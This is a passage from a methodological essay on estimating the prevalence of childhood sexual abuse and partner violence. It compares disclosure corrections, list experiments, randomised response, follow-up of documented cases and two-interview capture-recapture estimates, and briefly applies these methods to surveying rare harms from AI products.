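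The correction also assumes that the relationship holds in places and years that provided no evidence for it. The WHO published its study in 2005, while the surveys in the global analysis run from 1980 to 2023. Young Australians who describe abuse are much more likely than older ones to have already told someone, so willingness to tell interviewers may also be rising in some countries. If so, a correction from the early 2000s would inflate recent results. Cagney and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate true differences between countries from differences in disclosure.

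### Filling the gaps between surveys

After these adjustments, the researchers still had too few surveys for most countries, so they reused the ones they had. Because a person's history of childhood abuse is complete at 18, the prevalence among people aged 25 to 29 in 2015 should also describe those aged 20 to 24 in 2010 and those aged 30 to 34 in 2020. The researchers added these points to the data and doubled their uncertainty. Repeated surveys in Türkiye supported the assumption, since prevalence there varied little as each generation aged. But the surveys usually found less abuse among older respondents than among younger ones, and if people forget or stop disclosing abuse as they get older, a generation's answers will change over time.

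The main model then worked in three stages. First, a linear regression predicted prevalence from the data for both sexes, so the worldwide ratio between women and men influenced the predictions for each. The second stage smoothed the differences between these predictions and the survey results over time and across neighbouring places. Finally, a Gaussian process regression, which fits a flexible curve and gives less weight to uncertain data, produced estimates with uncertainty intervals. Where data were very sparse, a further smoothing step removed implausible trends.

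For 2023, the model estimates that 18.9% of women aged 20 or over had experienced abuse in childhood, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 16.0% to 25.2%. For men, the estimate is 14.8%, with an interval from 9.5% to 23.5%. The intervals overlap for most of their length, so the analysis provides little information about the size of the difference between the sexes.

Many of the country estimates rely on data from other countries. All 21 countries in North Africa and the Middle East have the same estimate for men, 14.9%, with an interval from 6.0% to 30.8%. The researchers found no survey of men in that region. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Brunei also share one figure for women and another for men. Viet Nam's figure for women (7.1%) is a national estimate, but its figure for men (15.9%) is a regional one, identical to those for Thailand, Myanmar and the Philippines. Comparing the two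 makes it appear that men in Viet Nam experienced more than twice as much abuse as women.

Smoothing also makes change hard to detect. Cagney and colleagues estimate that global prevalence among women aged 20 to 24 was 18.2% in 1990 and 18.6% in 2023, which they describe as relatively stable. But the interval for 1990 runs from 10.9% to 28.4%, so prevalence could have risen or fallen a lot, and they warn that extending surveys backwards and forwards in time may have masked progress. Repeating a survey in one country is more informative. *A systematic review of the global and regional estimates of the prevalence* (2026) cites two national surveys in Kenya, between which the lifetime prevalence of sexual violence against girls fell from 36.2% in 2010 to 25.2% in 2019.

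### How much the correction may have added

That review also estimates contact abuse before age 18, so its results can be compared with those of Cagney and colleagues. It pools 1,412 studies from 147 countries and finds rates of 12.4% for women and 10.0% for men, close to UNICEF's 2024 estimates. Cagney and colleagues' figures are about 50% higher for both sexes. They attribute the difference from other recent estimates mostly to their disclosure adjustment, which the review also gives as probably part of the reason.

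The gap between the two analyses varies by region, which suggests that the explanation is more complicated. For women in Australia and New Zealand, the estimates are 27.9% from Cagney and colleagues and 24.5% from the review. For women in South Asia, they are 26.8% and 10.0%, although the two analyses draw the region's borders slightly differently. Nearly a quarter of the world's people live in South Asia, so it alone could account for more than half of the global gap for women. The disclosure adjustment may have had an unusually large effect on South Asian surveys, particularly if few women there disclosed abuse in interviews. But the two teams also selected different studies and modelled them differently. Isolating the adjustment's effect would require running the same model with and without it.

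In the tablet survey of England and Wales, 13.9% of women and 4.1% of men reported abuse, while Cagney and colleagues estimate 24.4% and 16.5% for the whole United Kingdom. Even the lower end of their interval for men, 10.0%, is more than double the survey's figure. Differences in definitions and in the ages covered may explain part of the gap. Otherwise, either many British men conceal abuse even when answering on a private screen, or the model's estimate for them is too high. The model can't show which explanation is right, because it includes no independent measure of what respondents concealed.

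Cagney and colleagues write that they carried uncertainty through all steps of the analysis, but they list only the models for definitions, regression and smoothing as its sources, not the disclosure model. Even if their published intervals include the uncertainty in *a* and *b*, they do not cover the possibility that confidential answers are themselves wrong. The same objection applies more strongly to the review's intervals, which are far narrower, at 12.2% to 12.6% for women. The review's researchers caution that pooling more studies does not necessarily produce stronger evidence, since it can also bring in more weak measures and badly worded questions.

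Cagney and colleagues believe their results are probably still too low, because data are sparse and abuse is hard to measure. The results would be too low if some people conceal abuse even on a card, or if the correction for men is too small. They would be too high if some people marked the card by mistake, or if the relationship between the two kinds of answer has changed since it was measured. It seems safe to conclude that face-to-face surveys miss many cases in at least some populations, but the evidence for the size of a worldwide correction is much weaker.

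### One billion people

Flor, Spencer and colleagues (2026), in *Disease burden attributable to intimate partner violence against females and sexual violence*, estimate that 1.01 billion people aged 15 or over had experienced sexual violence in childhood, with an interval from 764 million to 1.48 billion. They use the same 460 sources and the same method as Cagney and colleagues, so their total does not independently support the percentages in that work. Their estimate is part of the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the harm to health from many causes. The total also does not show growth since earlier rounds of the study, which counted only abuse before age 15 and did not adjust for survey mode.

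Flor and colleagues also estimate that 608 million women and girls aged 15 or over have experienced physical or sexual violence from a partner. They describe adjusting the surveys behind this estimate for definitions, age groups and whether respondents had ever had a partner, but mention no adjustment for face-to-face interviews. They then rank risks by the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. Among women aged 15 to 49, partner violence ranks fourth and childhood sexual violence fifth. Only the estimate for childhood sexual violence is corrected for concealment from interviewers, so if women also conceal partner violence, it may be further ahead than the ranking shows.

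## Questions that conceal the individual's answer

The sealed cards in Uganda hid each child's answer from the interviewer, but the research team could still match it to the child afterwards. List experiments and randomised response are designed to hide each person's answer from everyone. Researchers can use the replies of a large group to estimate how common an experience is, but they normally can't tell from a single reply whether that person had it.

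### Counting statements on a list

In a list experiment, researchers randomly split a sample into two halves. One half hears a few harmless statements and says only how many of them are true. The other half hears the same statements plus a sensitive one. Because chance alone decides who hears which list, any systematic difference between the average counts should come from the extra statement:

estimated prevalence = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

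*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) illustrates the method with a survey about vote buying in Kenya's 2007 election. The four harmless statements covered experiences such as seeing campaign posters. People who heard only these gave an average count of 1.73. Those who also heard "You received money from a party or politician" averaged 1.93, which implies that about 20% had received money. For a third group, the added statement was about having voted for someone because of such a payment. Their average of 1.96 implies a rate of 23.5%. The share who voted for money can't exceed the share who received it, so at least one estimate must be wrong, probably because of chance.

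Blair and colleagues set out the method's two assumptions in a supplement to their paper. Respondents must include the sensitive statement in their count if it is true of them, and its presence must not change how they count the others. The first assumption is doubtful for anyone to whom every statement applies, because the maximum count reveals their answer. In Kenya, 12 of the 653 people whose list mentioned receiving money gave the maximum count of five. Others may have said four to avoid revealing that they had received money. Researchers try to prevent this by including both common and rare experiences among the harmless statements, so that few people have the highest or lowest possible count.

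### Letting a die choose the question

In randomised response, chance decides which question each person answers. Reiber, Bryce and Ulrich (2024), in *Self-protecting responses in randomized response designs*, give an example with a die. Respondents who roll one to four answer a sensitive question, such as whether a partner has ever assaulted them. Those who roll five or six answer a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday falls in the first half of the year. They say yes or no without revealing the roll. The expected share of yeses is:

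share of yeses = p × prevalence + (1 − p) × q

Here *p* is the probability of getting the sensitive question (two thirds) and *q* is the share of people for whom the true answer to the harmless question is yes (about half). Rearranging gives:

prevalence = (share of yeses − (1 − p) × q) ÷ p

Suppose 150 of 600 people say yes. About 200 people answered the birthday question, and about 100 of them should have said yes. The other 50 yeses came from the roughly 400 people who answered the sensitive question, so the estimated prevalence is 12.5%.

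In a variant called forced response, people who roll certain numbers must say yes whatever the truth. Research cited by Reiber and colleagues suggests respondents find this less acceptable than answering a harmless question. Under either design, someone who distrusts the procedure can say no whatever they roll. If a tenth of the 600 people did this, the expected number of yeses would fall from 150 to 135, and the estimate from 12.5% to 8.75%. If more than a third did it, the estimate would be negative.

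Reiber and colleagues tried to measure this behaviour in an online survey of German adults in 2020, with a target of 4,800 participants. They varied *p* and *q* across four groups to estimate the share of people who always say no. Some participants answered questions about being victims of physical partner violence, and others about committing it. The prevalence estimates for the previous three months were about 10%, and a model that allowed for people who always say no fitted the data better than one that did not.

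The researchers expected more automatic noes from people asked about committing violence, but found a high share among women asked about being victims. Everyone in the survey had exactly one partner, so the rates of victims and perpetrators should have matched, but the estimates differed in ways the researchers had not predicted. Even this more elaborate model can't show how many of the people who always said no were victims. It estimates the share of the sample who are victims and follow the instructions, which is a minimum for the true prevalence.

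### The loss of precision

Both methods protect respondents by adding noise to their answers, which makes the estimates less precise. The usual measure of precision is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that results from chance. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. For a sample of *N* people and a true prevalence of *π*, the squared standard errors are:

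direct question = π(1 − π) ÷ (N − 1)

list experiment = (π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C) ÷ (N − 1)

randomised response = s(1 − s) ÷ (N × p²)

The first formula assumes that everyone answers truthfully. In the second, *V* is the variance of the harmless counts and *C* is their covariance with the sensitive answer, which measures how much the two rise together. In past list experiments, Blair and colleagues found averages of 0.75 for *V* and 0.025 for *C*. In the third, *s* is the expected share of yes answers. The table applies these formulas to 2,000 people, using the die and the birthday question for randomised response.

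| Method | Standard error at a true rate of 10% | At a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.67 points | 0.22 points |
| Randomised response | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |
| List experiment | 4.0 points | 3.9 points |

To match the precision of a direct question, a list experiment needs about 35 times as many people when the true rate is 10%, and over 300 times as many when it is 1%. The ratio grows because estimates from a direct question become more precise as the experience becomes rarer, while the noise from the list's harmless statements hardly changes.

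A list experiment can still be worth using if enough people conceal the truth when asked directly. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* reports that the direct estimate must be wrong by more than 3.9 percentage points before a list experiment with 2,000 people is likely to be closer to the truth, or by more than 5.6 points with 1,000 people. But if only 3% of people have had an experience, concealment can't lower the direct estimate by more than three points, and guessing zero would typically be more accurate than running a standard list experiment on 2,000 people.

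Comparing groups is harder still. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment with 2,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if their rates differ by more than 20 percentage points. Few surveys are therefore large enough for a list experiment to provide separate correction factors for men and women.

Better designs make the estimates somewhat more precise. In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists, and the sensitive statement appears in one of them. This roughly halves the variance and would reduce the standard error from 4.0 points to about 2.8. Researchers can also ask everyone directly and use the list only to look for concealment among those who say no. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) found that this reduced the sampling variance by 14% to 67%. Asking directly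 also helps check the list, because the sensitive statement should raise the average count by exactly one among people who have already said yes. But the variance tends to fall less when few people say yes to the direct question, so this design helps least with rare experiences.

### Comparisons with direct questions

Many researchers have tried list experiments on violence by partners or in war, and some of their samples included men. *Disclosure of intimate partner violence by men and women* (Christopher, Drame and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,555 women and 744 men aged 40 or over in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania. *Exposure to wartime sexual violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Schaub, Greiner-Filsinger and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 2,059 adults about the war of 1992–1995. *Using a List Experiment to Measure Intimate Partner Violence* (Gilligan, Hidrobo and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,399 women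 in rural Ethiopia about nine kinds of partner violence in the previous 13 months. The table gives the most and least common of the nine.

| Country and group | Type of violence | Direct question | List experiment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, men | Physical, by a partner | 3.8% | 30.3% (19.2 to 41.4) |
| Tanzania, men | Sexual, by a partner | 2.7% | 13.3% (2.8 to 23.8) |
| Tanzania, women | Physical, by a partner | 28.0% | 24.2% (16.7 to 31.7) |
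| Tanzania, women | Sexual, by a partner | 3.6% | 18.7% (11.7 to 25.7) |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, both sexes | Sexual, in war, against the respondent | 1.6% | 2.4% (−5.4 to 10.2) |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, both sexes | Sexual, in war, against a family member | 6.0% | 9.6% (3.0 to 16.1) |
| Ethiopia, women | Emotional, by a partner (most common kind) | 10.3% | 4.5% (−11.8 to 20.8) |
| Ethiopia, women | Sexual, by a partner (least common kind) | 1.6% | −6.5% (−21.6 to 8.6) |

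The Tanzanian results are the strongest evidence here of concealment by men. When asked directly, women were seven times as likely as men to report physical violence from a partner. In the list experiment, the men's estimated rate was slightly higher than the women's, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The list experiment did not raise every estimate, so a general fault in the method is less likely to explain the results. Christopher and colleagues suggest that women speak openly about physical violence because it is widely tolerated, while sexual violence carries more stigma. However, the direct question about sexual violence used the word "raped", which some people may not apply to a partner. The researchers treat the results as a sign of a discrepancy, not as exact rates.

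A survey in Sri Lanka found an even larger relative gap. Traunmüller, Kijewski and Freitag (2019), in *The Silent Victims of Sexual Violence During War*, estimate that about 13% of the population experienced sexual assault during the civil war. The figure from direct questioning was 1.4%, according to a summary in the Peace Science Digest. USAID's *Using List Experiments to Measure Prevalence of Sexual Violence* (2019) reports that the increase was especially large among men. *Method Matters* (Cullen, 2020) found, in a randomised comparison among women, that the list experiment doubled the estimated rate of partner violence in Rwanda and raised it by up to 39% in Nigeria.

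In Bosnia and Herzegovina, respondents answered the direct questions alone on a tablet, and the list estimates did not differ significantly from the direct ones. Schaub and colleagues take this as independent confirmation that the direct answers are reliable. The list estimate for violence against family members is at least precise enough to rule out a rate of zero. The interval for violence against respondents themselves includes both zero and six times the direct figure, so that estimate does little to confirm the direct answers.

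In Ethiopia, four of the nine list estimates were negative. Gilligan and colleagues attribute this to "fleeing", where respondents lower their whole count to distance themselves from a list that mentions violence. But the estimates had standard errors of about eight points, so chance alone would make about three of the nine negative even if the direct answers were correct and the list worked perfectly. The researchers found more signs of fleeing among women who felt in control of their lives, but they examined several subgroups, and this result fell just short of statistical significance.

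Much better evidence of fleeing comes from Norway. *Is it Time to Put a Moratorium on List Experiments* (Kotsadam and Løvgren, 2025) used a double list experiment with more than 24,000 people in a national crime survey. In both lists, adding a statement about domestic violence significantly lowered the average count. Victims leaving that statement out of their count can't explain the drop, because even if all of them did so, the average would stay the same. Some respondents must have changed how they counted the harmless statements.

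Results elsewhere are also mixed. Gilligan and colleagues cite studies in Peru and Ethiopia in which the two methods gave similar rates of partner violence, and others in Vietnam and Burkina Faso in which the list gave higher rates. In Kerala, India, the list gave a higher rate for partner violence but a lower one for harassment on public transport. Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments on many subjects, mostly political. In the 196 where researchers expected people to conceal something, the direct question gave a rate only 3.5 percentage points lower on average, according to the corrected figures. Even that gap may be too large, because several researchers told Blair and colleagues that they had not published list experiments that found nothing.

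### Why the estimates go wrong

A list experiment requires people to remember several statements, judge each one and keep a running total. Some may give up and pick a number. If they choose at random from all possible counts, they will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. The estimate counts that difference as prevalence, so if 10% of respondents answer this way, the list experiment will show a prevalence of 5% even if the event never happened to anyone.

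Random answers could inflate the results that look most like successes. In Sri Lanka, random answers from about a quarter of respondents could account for the whole gap between the list and direct-question estimates. In Tanzania, more than half of the men would have had to answer randomly to explain the gap for physical violence, which seems much less likely. A higher estimate is therefore not necessarily more accurate, just as extra marks on the Ugandan cards might have been mistakes.

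Fleeing has the opposite effect, which can be just as large. If 5% of people who see the sensitive statement lower their count by two, the estimate falls by ten percentage points. People who have never experienced violence may also do this, because saying that nothing on the list applies is the only sure way to make that clear, whereas they could simply answer no to a direct question.

Both methods also depend on trust. Gilligan and colleagues cite a study in Côte d'Ivoire in which people were unwilling to disclose sensitive behaviour even when randomised response guaranteed their anonymity. Reiber and colleagues mention several studies in which randomised response was no more accurate than direct questions, possibly because people misunderstood the instructions or doubted that it would protect them. Neither method can recover experiences that people have forgotten or don't recognise as fitting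 the question.

### Rare harms from AI

These limits matter for AI harms that affect a small share of the population. If 1% of adults have suffered a particular harm, researchers who want a standard error of 0.25 percentage points would need about 1,600 people for a direct question, 52,000 for randomised response with a die, and 500,000 for a standard list experiment. For a harm that affects one person in 1,000, the same relative precision would require about 16,000, 5 million and 50 million people respectively.

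A larger sample would not remove the bias from careless answers. If 1% of respondents picked a number at random, the list estimate would rise by half a percentage point, which is five times the true rate of a harm that affects one in 1,000 people.

For rare harms, a direct question can therefore be the better choice even if many victims conceal what happened. If half the victims of a harm with a true rate of 1% say no, a direct question will give an estimate of about 0.5%. That error of half a point is far smaller than the list experiment's standard error of 3.9 points with 2,000 people. Letting people answer privately on a screen may reduce concealment without adding deliberate noise.

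Indirect methods are more promising for embarrassing AI harms that affect a tenth or more of some group, as emotional dependence on a chatbot might. Even then, researchers would need thousands of respondents and should first test whether people understand the task.

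## Follow-up of documented cases and repeated interviews

Cards, private questionnaires and list experiments all compare one set of answers with another, so none shows directly whether the answers are true. To measure sensitivity, researchers need people whose abuse was documented at the time. They can interview these people years later, without mentioning the record, and count how many disclose the documented abuse.

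### Women with hospital records

*Recall of Childhood Trauma* (Williams, 1994) followed up girls from a large city in the north-eastern United States. In the early 1970s, the authorities sent every reported victim of sexual abuse to the city hospital, where researchers recorded the details of 206 girls aged 12 or under. About 17 years later, Williams's team interviewed 136 of them. She excluded four whose records described no sexual contact and three who said they or someone else had made up the original report, which left 129 women aged 18 to 31.

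The interviews lasted about three hours and included 14 detailed questions about sexual abuse. The researchers told the women that they were following up people who had received care at the hospital as children, and that the questions would cover sensitive subjects. They did not mention the records of abuse, though some women made the connection themselves. Two raters then compared the women's answers with the records. They counted any abuse by the same perpetrator as a match, even if the woman described a different occasion or gave the wrong age.

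Even so, 49 of the women (38%) did not disclose the documented abuse. But 33 of those 49 described abuse by someone else, and only 16 women, or 12% of the sample, said they had never experienced any. The interview therefore had a sensitivity of 62% for the documented abuse and 88% for whether a woman had ever experienced abuse. The 88% is the relevant figure for a prevalence survey, which counts each person once, and the 62% is relevant for a survey that asks who the perpetrators were. The 88% may be too high for the general population, though, because about two thirds of these women disclosed abuse by more than one perpetrator or on other occasions. Where most victims have only one experience, a survey would miss more of them.

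Williams believes that most of the 49 had forgotten. They were as willing as the other women to talk about other abuse (68% of both groups did), and women who disclosed other very private matters were no more likely to mention the documented abuse. About 60% of the women who were under seven at the time of the documented abuse did not disclose it, compared with 28% of those who were older. Mistaken records are an unlikely explanation, since 12 of the 23 women with the strongest original evidence did not disclose the abuse either.

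Forgetting is a weaker explanation when little time has passed. Lyon (2009), in *Abuse Disclosure*, cites a study in which victims questioned within a year did not mention a third of the rapes known to the police. In another, 19% of adolescents with open, substantiated cases of sexual abuse denied the abuse to researchers. The remedy depends on why someone does not disclose. More privacy may help someone who is concealing abuse, while someone who has forgotten it needs questions that prompt the memory.

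### Children from criminal cases

Goodman, Ghetti and colleagues (2003) obtained a very different result in *A prospective study of memory for child sexual abuse*. They had studied 217 children aged 4 to 17 who were victims in criminal prosecutions in the 1980s. About 13 years later, the researchers telephoned 175 of them, describing the study as one of legal attitudes and experiences. The researchers could tell whether 168 of them had disclosed the documented abuse, and only 26 had not.

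| | Williams | Goodman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the cases | Hospital examinations | Criminal prosecutions |
| People in the analysis | 129 women | 168 women and men |
| Interview | In person, about 17 years later | By telephone, about 13 years later |
| Did not disclose the documented abuse | 38% | 15.5% |
| Disclosed only other abuse | 26% | 4% |
| Said they had never experienced abuse | 12% | 10% |

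Almost all of the gap comes from people who disclosed only other abuse. Goodman and colleagues suggest that Williams may have wrongly counted some women as describing other abuse when they were describing the documented abuse. Goodman's team had fuller records, with information from prosecutors, caregivers and the children themselves. Williams's lenient matching should have limited such mistakes, but it could not make up for details missing from a record.

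Age explains little of the difference. When Goodman and colleagues looked only at people abused by the age of 12, the share who did not disclose the abuse rose only slightly, to 17%. The racial make-up of the samples may explain more. Williams's sample was 86% African American, and in Goodman's study 30% of African Americans did not disclose the documented abuse, compared with about 12% of white participants. But the 30% is based on only about 20 people.

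The prosecutions may also have affected later disclosure. Freyd (2003), in *Memory for Abuse*, questions what a prosecution sample can show about people whose cases never went to court. Children in a criminal case have to describe the abuse repeatedly, which could strengthen their memory of it and make them more used to talking about it. Goodman and colleagues found that the extent of a child's involvement in the case did not predict later disclosure. But everyone in their sample had been part of a prosecution, so this comparison can't show the effect of having no prosecution. They did find more disclosure among people whose mothers had supported them and among those who had experienced more severe abuse. Maternal support and severe abuse may both be more common in cases that reach court.

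The two studies found similar sensitivities, about 88% and 90%, for whether someone has ever experienced abuse, which is the question that matters most to a prevalence survey. The agreement may be luck, since a third follow-up study, by Widom and Morris, found that 37% of people with documented sexual abuse disclosed none.

### Childhood records and later answers in larger samples

*Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment* (Baldwin, Reuben et al., 2019) pooled 16 studies covering 25,471 people. Each study compared information gathered during childhood, such as agency records or parents' accounts, with what the children themselves said later. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two sources agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For all kinds of maltreatment combined, kappa was only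 0.19.

In the eight studies of sexual abuse, 45% of people with a childhood record of it later disclosed it, and 25% of those who disclosed it had a record. The first figure resembles a sensitivity, but it is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 18% to 75%). Records and disclosures also disagree for reasons other than people staying silent. *Why do prospective and retrospective measures of maltreatment differ?* (Coleman, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that compared records of childhood up to age 7 with memories of childhood up to age 16. It also notes that child-protection agencies use stricter definitions than researchers do.

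The second figure is more likely to mean that most abuse never enters a record than that three quarters of the people who disclosed abuse were mistaken. *Adult retrospective report of child abuse and prospective indicators of childhood harm* used a broader measure than recorded abuse and found signs of a harmful environment for 52% of the adults who disclosed abuse. The researchers think gaps in the records explain the other 48% more plausibly than false memories do, though they can't rule false memories out.

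People seem to remember plain facts about childhood well. Baldwin and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.83 for the loss of a parent. Agreement on maltreatment was higher in studies that used interviews (0.22) than in those that used questionnaires (0.11), perhaps because an interviewer can explain what a question means. This is some evidence that the most private method is not always the most accurate.

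*Agreement between retrospective and prospective assessments of childhood abuse revisited*, a later study, found much better agreement between abuse documented from birth to age 17 and answers given at 19 and 26. Kappa was 0.46 for the answers at 19, 0.51 for those at 26, and 0.56 for the two combined. Asking again evidently recovered some cases that a single interview had missed.

### Estimating the total from two interviews

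Repeated interviews can also provide an estimate of sensitivity without any records. Suppose two interviews with the same sample each find 100 people who disclose abuse, and 50 people disclose it both times. If nobody says yes by mistake, and disclosing at one interview makes a person no more or less likely to disclose at the other, then the 100 people found by the second interview are a fair sample of everyone who experienced abuse. The first interview had found 50 of them, so its sensitivity is one half. It found 100 people altogether, so the total must be 200:

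estimated total = found at first interview × found at second ÷ found at both

The two interviews found 150 different people, and the estimate adds 50 who stayed silent both times. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping, and researchers can also apply it to two overlapping databases.

In *The stability of child abuse reports*, Fergusson, Horwood and Woodward (2000) questioned a New Zealand birth cohort of roughly 1,000 people at ages 18 and 21. By Lyon's counts, 100 people disclosed sexual abuse at 18 and 83 at 21, but only 46 did so both times. The estimated total number of people abused is 100 × 83 ÷ 46, or about 180, which implies that the interviews had sensitivities of 55% and 46%. Estimated prevalence is then about 18%, compared with 10% and 8% in the separate interviews and 14% if everyone who disclosed at least once is counted.

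Fergusson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with latent class analysis, which infers each person's true history from the pattern of their answers. They estimated that people who had been abused said no about half the time when asked about it, and that no one falsely said yes.

The counts alone don't prove this, because they would fit equally well if only about 44 people had experienced abuse, all of them said yes both times, and 6% of the others at 18 and 4% at 21 said yes by mistake. Prevalence would then be about 4%, a quarter of the other estimate. Most of the other evidence favours concealment or forgetting. Many people with documented abuse say no when asked, so it is implausible that everyone who had been abused said yes both times. Lyon adds that misunderstandings should mostly affect borderline experiences, yet the New Zealanders were, if anything, less consistent about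 more serious abuse.

The same cohort also illustrates how a survey can overstate the rate of earlier disclosure when some victims don't report their abuse to the interviewer. Of those who disclosed abuse at 18, only 13% said they had never told anyone before. But by the estimate above, nearly half of those who had experienced abuse did not tell the interviewer, and Lyon argues that most of them had probably never told anyone else either.

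Other repeated interviews suggest higher sensitivity. Lyon cites a study in which patients at a gynaecology clinic were interviewed twice, three months apart. They mentioned 155 instances of abuse the first time and 136 the second, with 114 in common. The same calculation gives an estimated total of 185 instances, and sensitivities of 84% for the first interview and 74% for the second. The patients had chronic pain and may have thought about their histories more than most people, and the interval was short.

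*Stability of childhood maltreatment self-reports* (Coleman, Al-Jaber and colleagues, 2026) is the largest review of repeated answers. It pools 49 studies with an average interval of 2.4 years and finds a correlation of 0.79 between first and later answers. The correlation was lower in samples that represented a population (0.62) and among people first questioned at 18 or younger (0.65), which may help explain the New Zealand result. Coleman and colleagues estimate that 20% of people changed their answer, 11% from yes to no and 9% from no to yes. The true share in the general population is probably higher, because this estimate combines prevalence rates from population samples with the 0.79 correlation from all kinds of sample.

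### When the same people stay silent twice

Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, because a person may conceal abuse at every interview. Coleman and colleagues suggest that childhood records and adult answers agree poorly mainly because of lasting differences in how people recall maltreatment, not because answers change between interviews. If so, a second interview is likely to miss the same people as the first, and the two-count estimate will be too low.

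The table shows how different patterns of silence affect the estimate. The figures are hypothetical, and nobody in them says yes by mistake.

| Pattern of disclosure | First interview | Second interview | Both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 50% chance of disclosing each time | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| As above, plus 100 people who never disclose | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 | 300 |
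| Half have an 80% chance each time, half a 20% chance | 100 | 100 | 68 | 147 | 200 |
| As in the first row, but 10 people don't repeat their disclosure | 100 | 90 | 40 | 225 | 200 |

The first two rows produce identical data, so the answers can't show whether the extra 100 people exist. More interviews of the same kind wouldn't help, because these people would say no in those too. In the third row nobody is permanently silent, yet the estimate still misses more than a quarter of the total. People who are willing to disclose tend to do so in both interviews, which increases the overlap and makes the interviews look more sensitive than they are.

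The last row shows the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Some people may not disclose abuse a second time, because they feel that once is enough or have learned that a yes leads to more questions. Williams tried to keep women from learning this during her interviews by asking at first only for the woman's age and her relationship to the perpetrator, and leaving other details until she had gone through the whole list. Mistaken yeses also tend to make the estimate too high, because few people make the same mistake twice.

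Forgetting and concealment may affect the overlap differently. Someone who has forgotten abuse that happened when they were four will probably still not remember it three years later, but someone who was too embarrassed to report it at 18 might do so at 21. Some people do disclose later. Lyon notes that 12 of the 26 people who did not disclose the documented abuse in Goodman and colleagues' first interview disclosed it when the researchers asked again.

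Changing the survey mode for the second interview could make the two counts more independent, because people deterred by the first mode may disclose abuse in the second. In another New Zealand study that Lyon cites, 15% of the women who disclosed abuse by a close family member did so only in writing, not to the interviewer. Changing the mode would still miss people who would not disclose abuse in any form.

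### Correcting a survey for known errors

If researchers have estimates of sensitivity and specificity, they can correct a survey's result with the formula given earlier:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 12% of respondents say yes, sensitivity is 50%, as in the New Zealand cohort, and specificity is 99%. The true rate is then 0.11 ÷ 0.49, or about 22%. If only 1% of respondents say yes, the same calculation gives 0 ÷ 0.49, or zero. Mistakes alone could then have produced every yes in the survey, but this doesn't prove that the experience never happens. If fewer than 1% say yes, the formula gives a negative rate, so either at least one of the assumed values is wrong or chance has lowered the result.

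| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if 12% say yes | True rate if 1% say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 23.2% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 99% | 22.4% | 0% |
| 85% | 100% | 14.1% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 99.5% | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| 85% | 99% | 13.1% | 0% |

When 12% of respondents say yes, the corrected rate depends mainly on sensitivity, and a one-point difference in specificity changes it very little. When 1% say yes, the same difference determines whether the corrected rate is double the observed rate or zero. Researchers studying a common experience should therefore focus on finding out how many people conceal it, while those studying a rare one first need to know how many people say yes by mistake.

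Specificity is harder to measure than sensitivity. Follow-up studies of documented cases measure only sensitivity, because no record can show that someone was never abused. Fergusson and colleagues used a statistical model to infer that there were few false yeses, but even a good model is unlikely to distinguish a specificity of 99% from one of 99.5% in a sample of 1,000. For some AI harms, researchers could partly check specificity by asking the same questions of people who have never used the product. Any who said it had harmed them through their own use would be mistaken.

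The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the survey as in the study that measured them. A sensitivity measured in a three-hour interview with 14 questions would be too high for a survey that asks one question by telephone.

### Whether hidden cases resemble documented ones

The most serious objection to using documented cases is that somebody had already discovered the abuse. Lyon points out that abuse often enters a record because the child was willing to talk about it. If these people are still more willing to talk as adults, their answers will overstate how well a survey detects abuse among people who never told anyone. Williams adds that people who have never discussed their abuse may also be more likely to forget it.

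Lyon's evidence includes children whose abuse was first discovered through outside evidence, such as a medical test, rather than because they had told someone. Fewer than half of them disclosed the abuse when questioned. Critics reply that these children were not typical, and suggest that poor African American children may be unusually reluctant to disclose abuse. Lyon doubts this explanation but agrees that representative samples are needed. In any case, children may still depend on their abuser, so their silence does not directly measure how adults would answer a survey decades later.

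Follow-up of documented cases can also underestimate a survey's sensitivity if the cases involve younger children than the survey covers. All the girls in Williams's sample were 12 or younger when they were abused, and a third were under seven. Most prevalence surveys cover abuse up to the age of 18. In the American telephone surveys described earlier, about half of the girls who had experienced contact abuse first experienced it between 14 and 17, when lasting memories are much more likely.

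The New Zealand study partly avoids the objection because it drew its participants from a general birth cohort rather than official files. Its estimate of about 50% is lower than the sensitivity in either Williams's study or Goodman and colleagues', as one would expect if hidden cases are harder to find. But it still relies on people who disclosed abuse at least once. Both kinds of study miss people who stayed silent about their abuse and would not disclose it in any interview.

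The possible error is large because documented cases are a small share of all cases. Lyon estimates that only about 10% of the abuse disclosed in population surveys ever reached the authorities. Suppose that 10% of all cases are documented, that 85% of the people in those cases disclose abuse in a survey, and that 50% of the others do. The overall sensitivity is then 53.5%. If the true prevalence is 20% and nobody reports abuse that didn't happen, the survey will find a prevalence of 10.7%. Dividing that figure by 85%, the sensitivity in the documented cases, raises it only to 12.6%, which still leaves out more than a third of the people who experienced abuse.

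## Why men disclose less, and what it does to the estimates

Williams followed up only women, so the sensitivities she measured may not apply to men. Surveys usually find that men and boys disclose abuse less often than women and girls. This can mean that male victims are less likely to have ever told anyone, to have their case reach an authority, or to say yes in the survey itself. The gap in reports to authorities distorts official counts, and the gap in survey answers distorts prevalence estimates.

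### Telling someone

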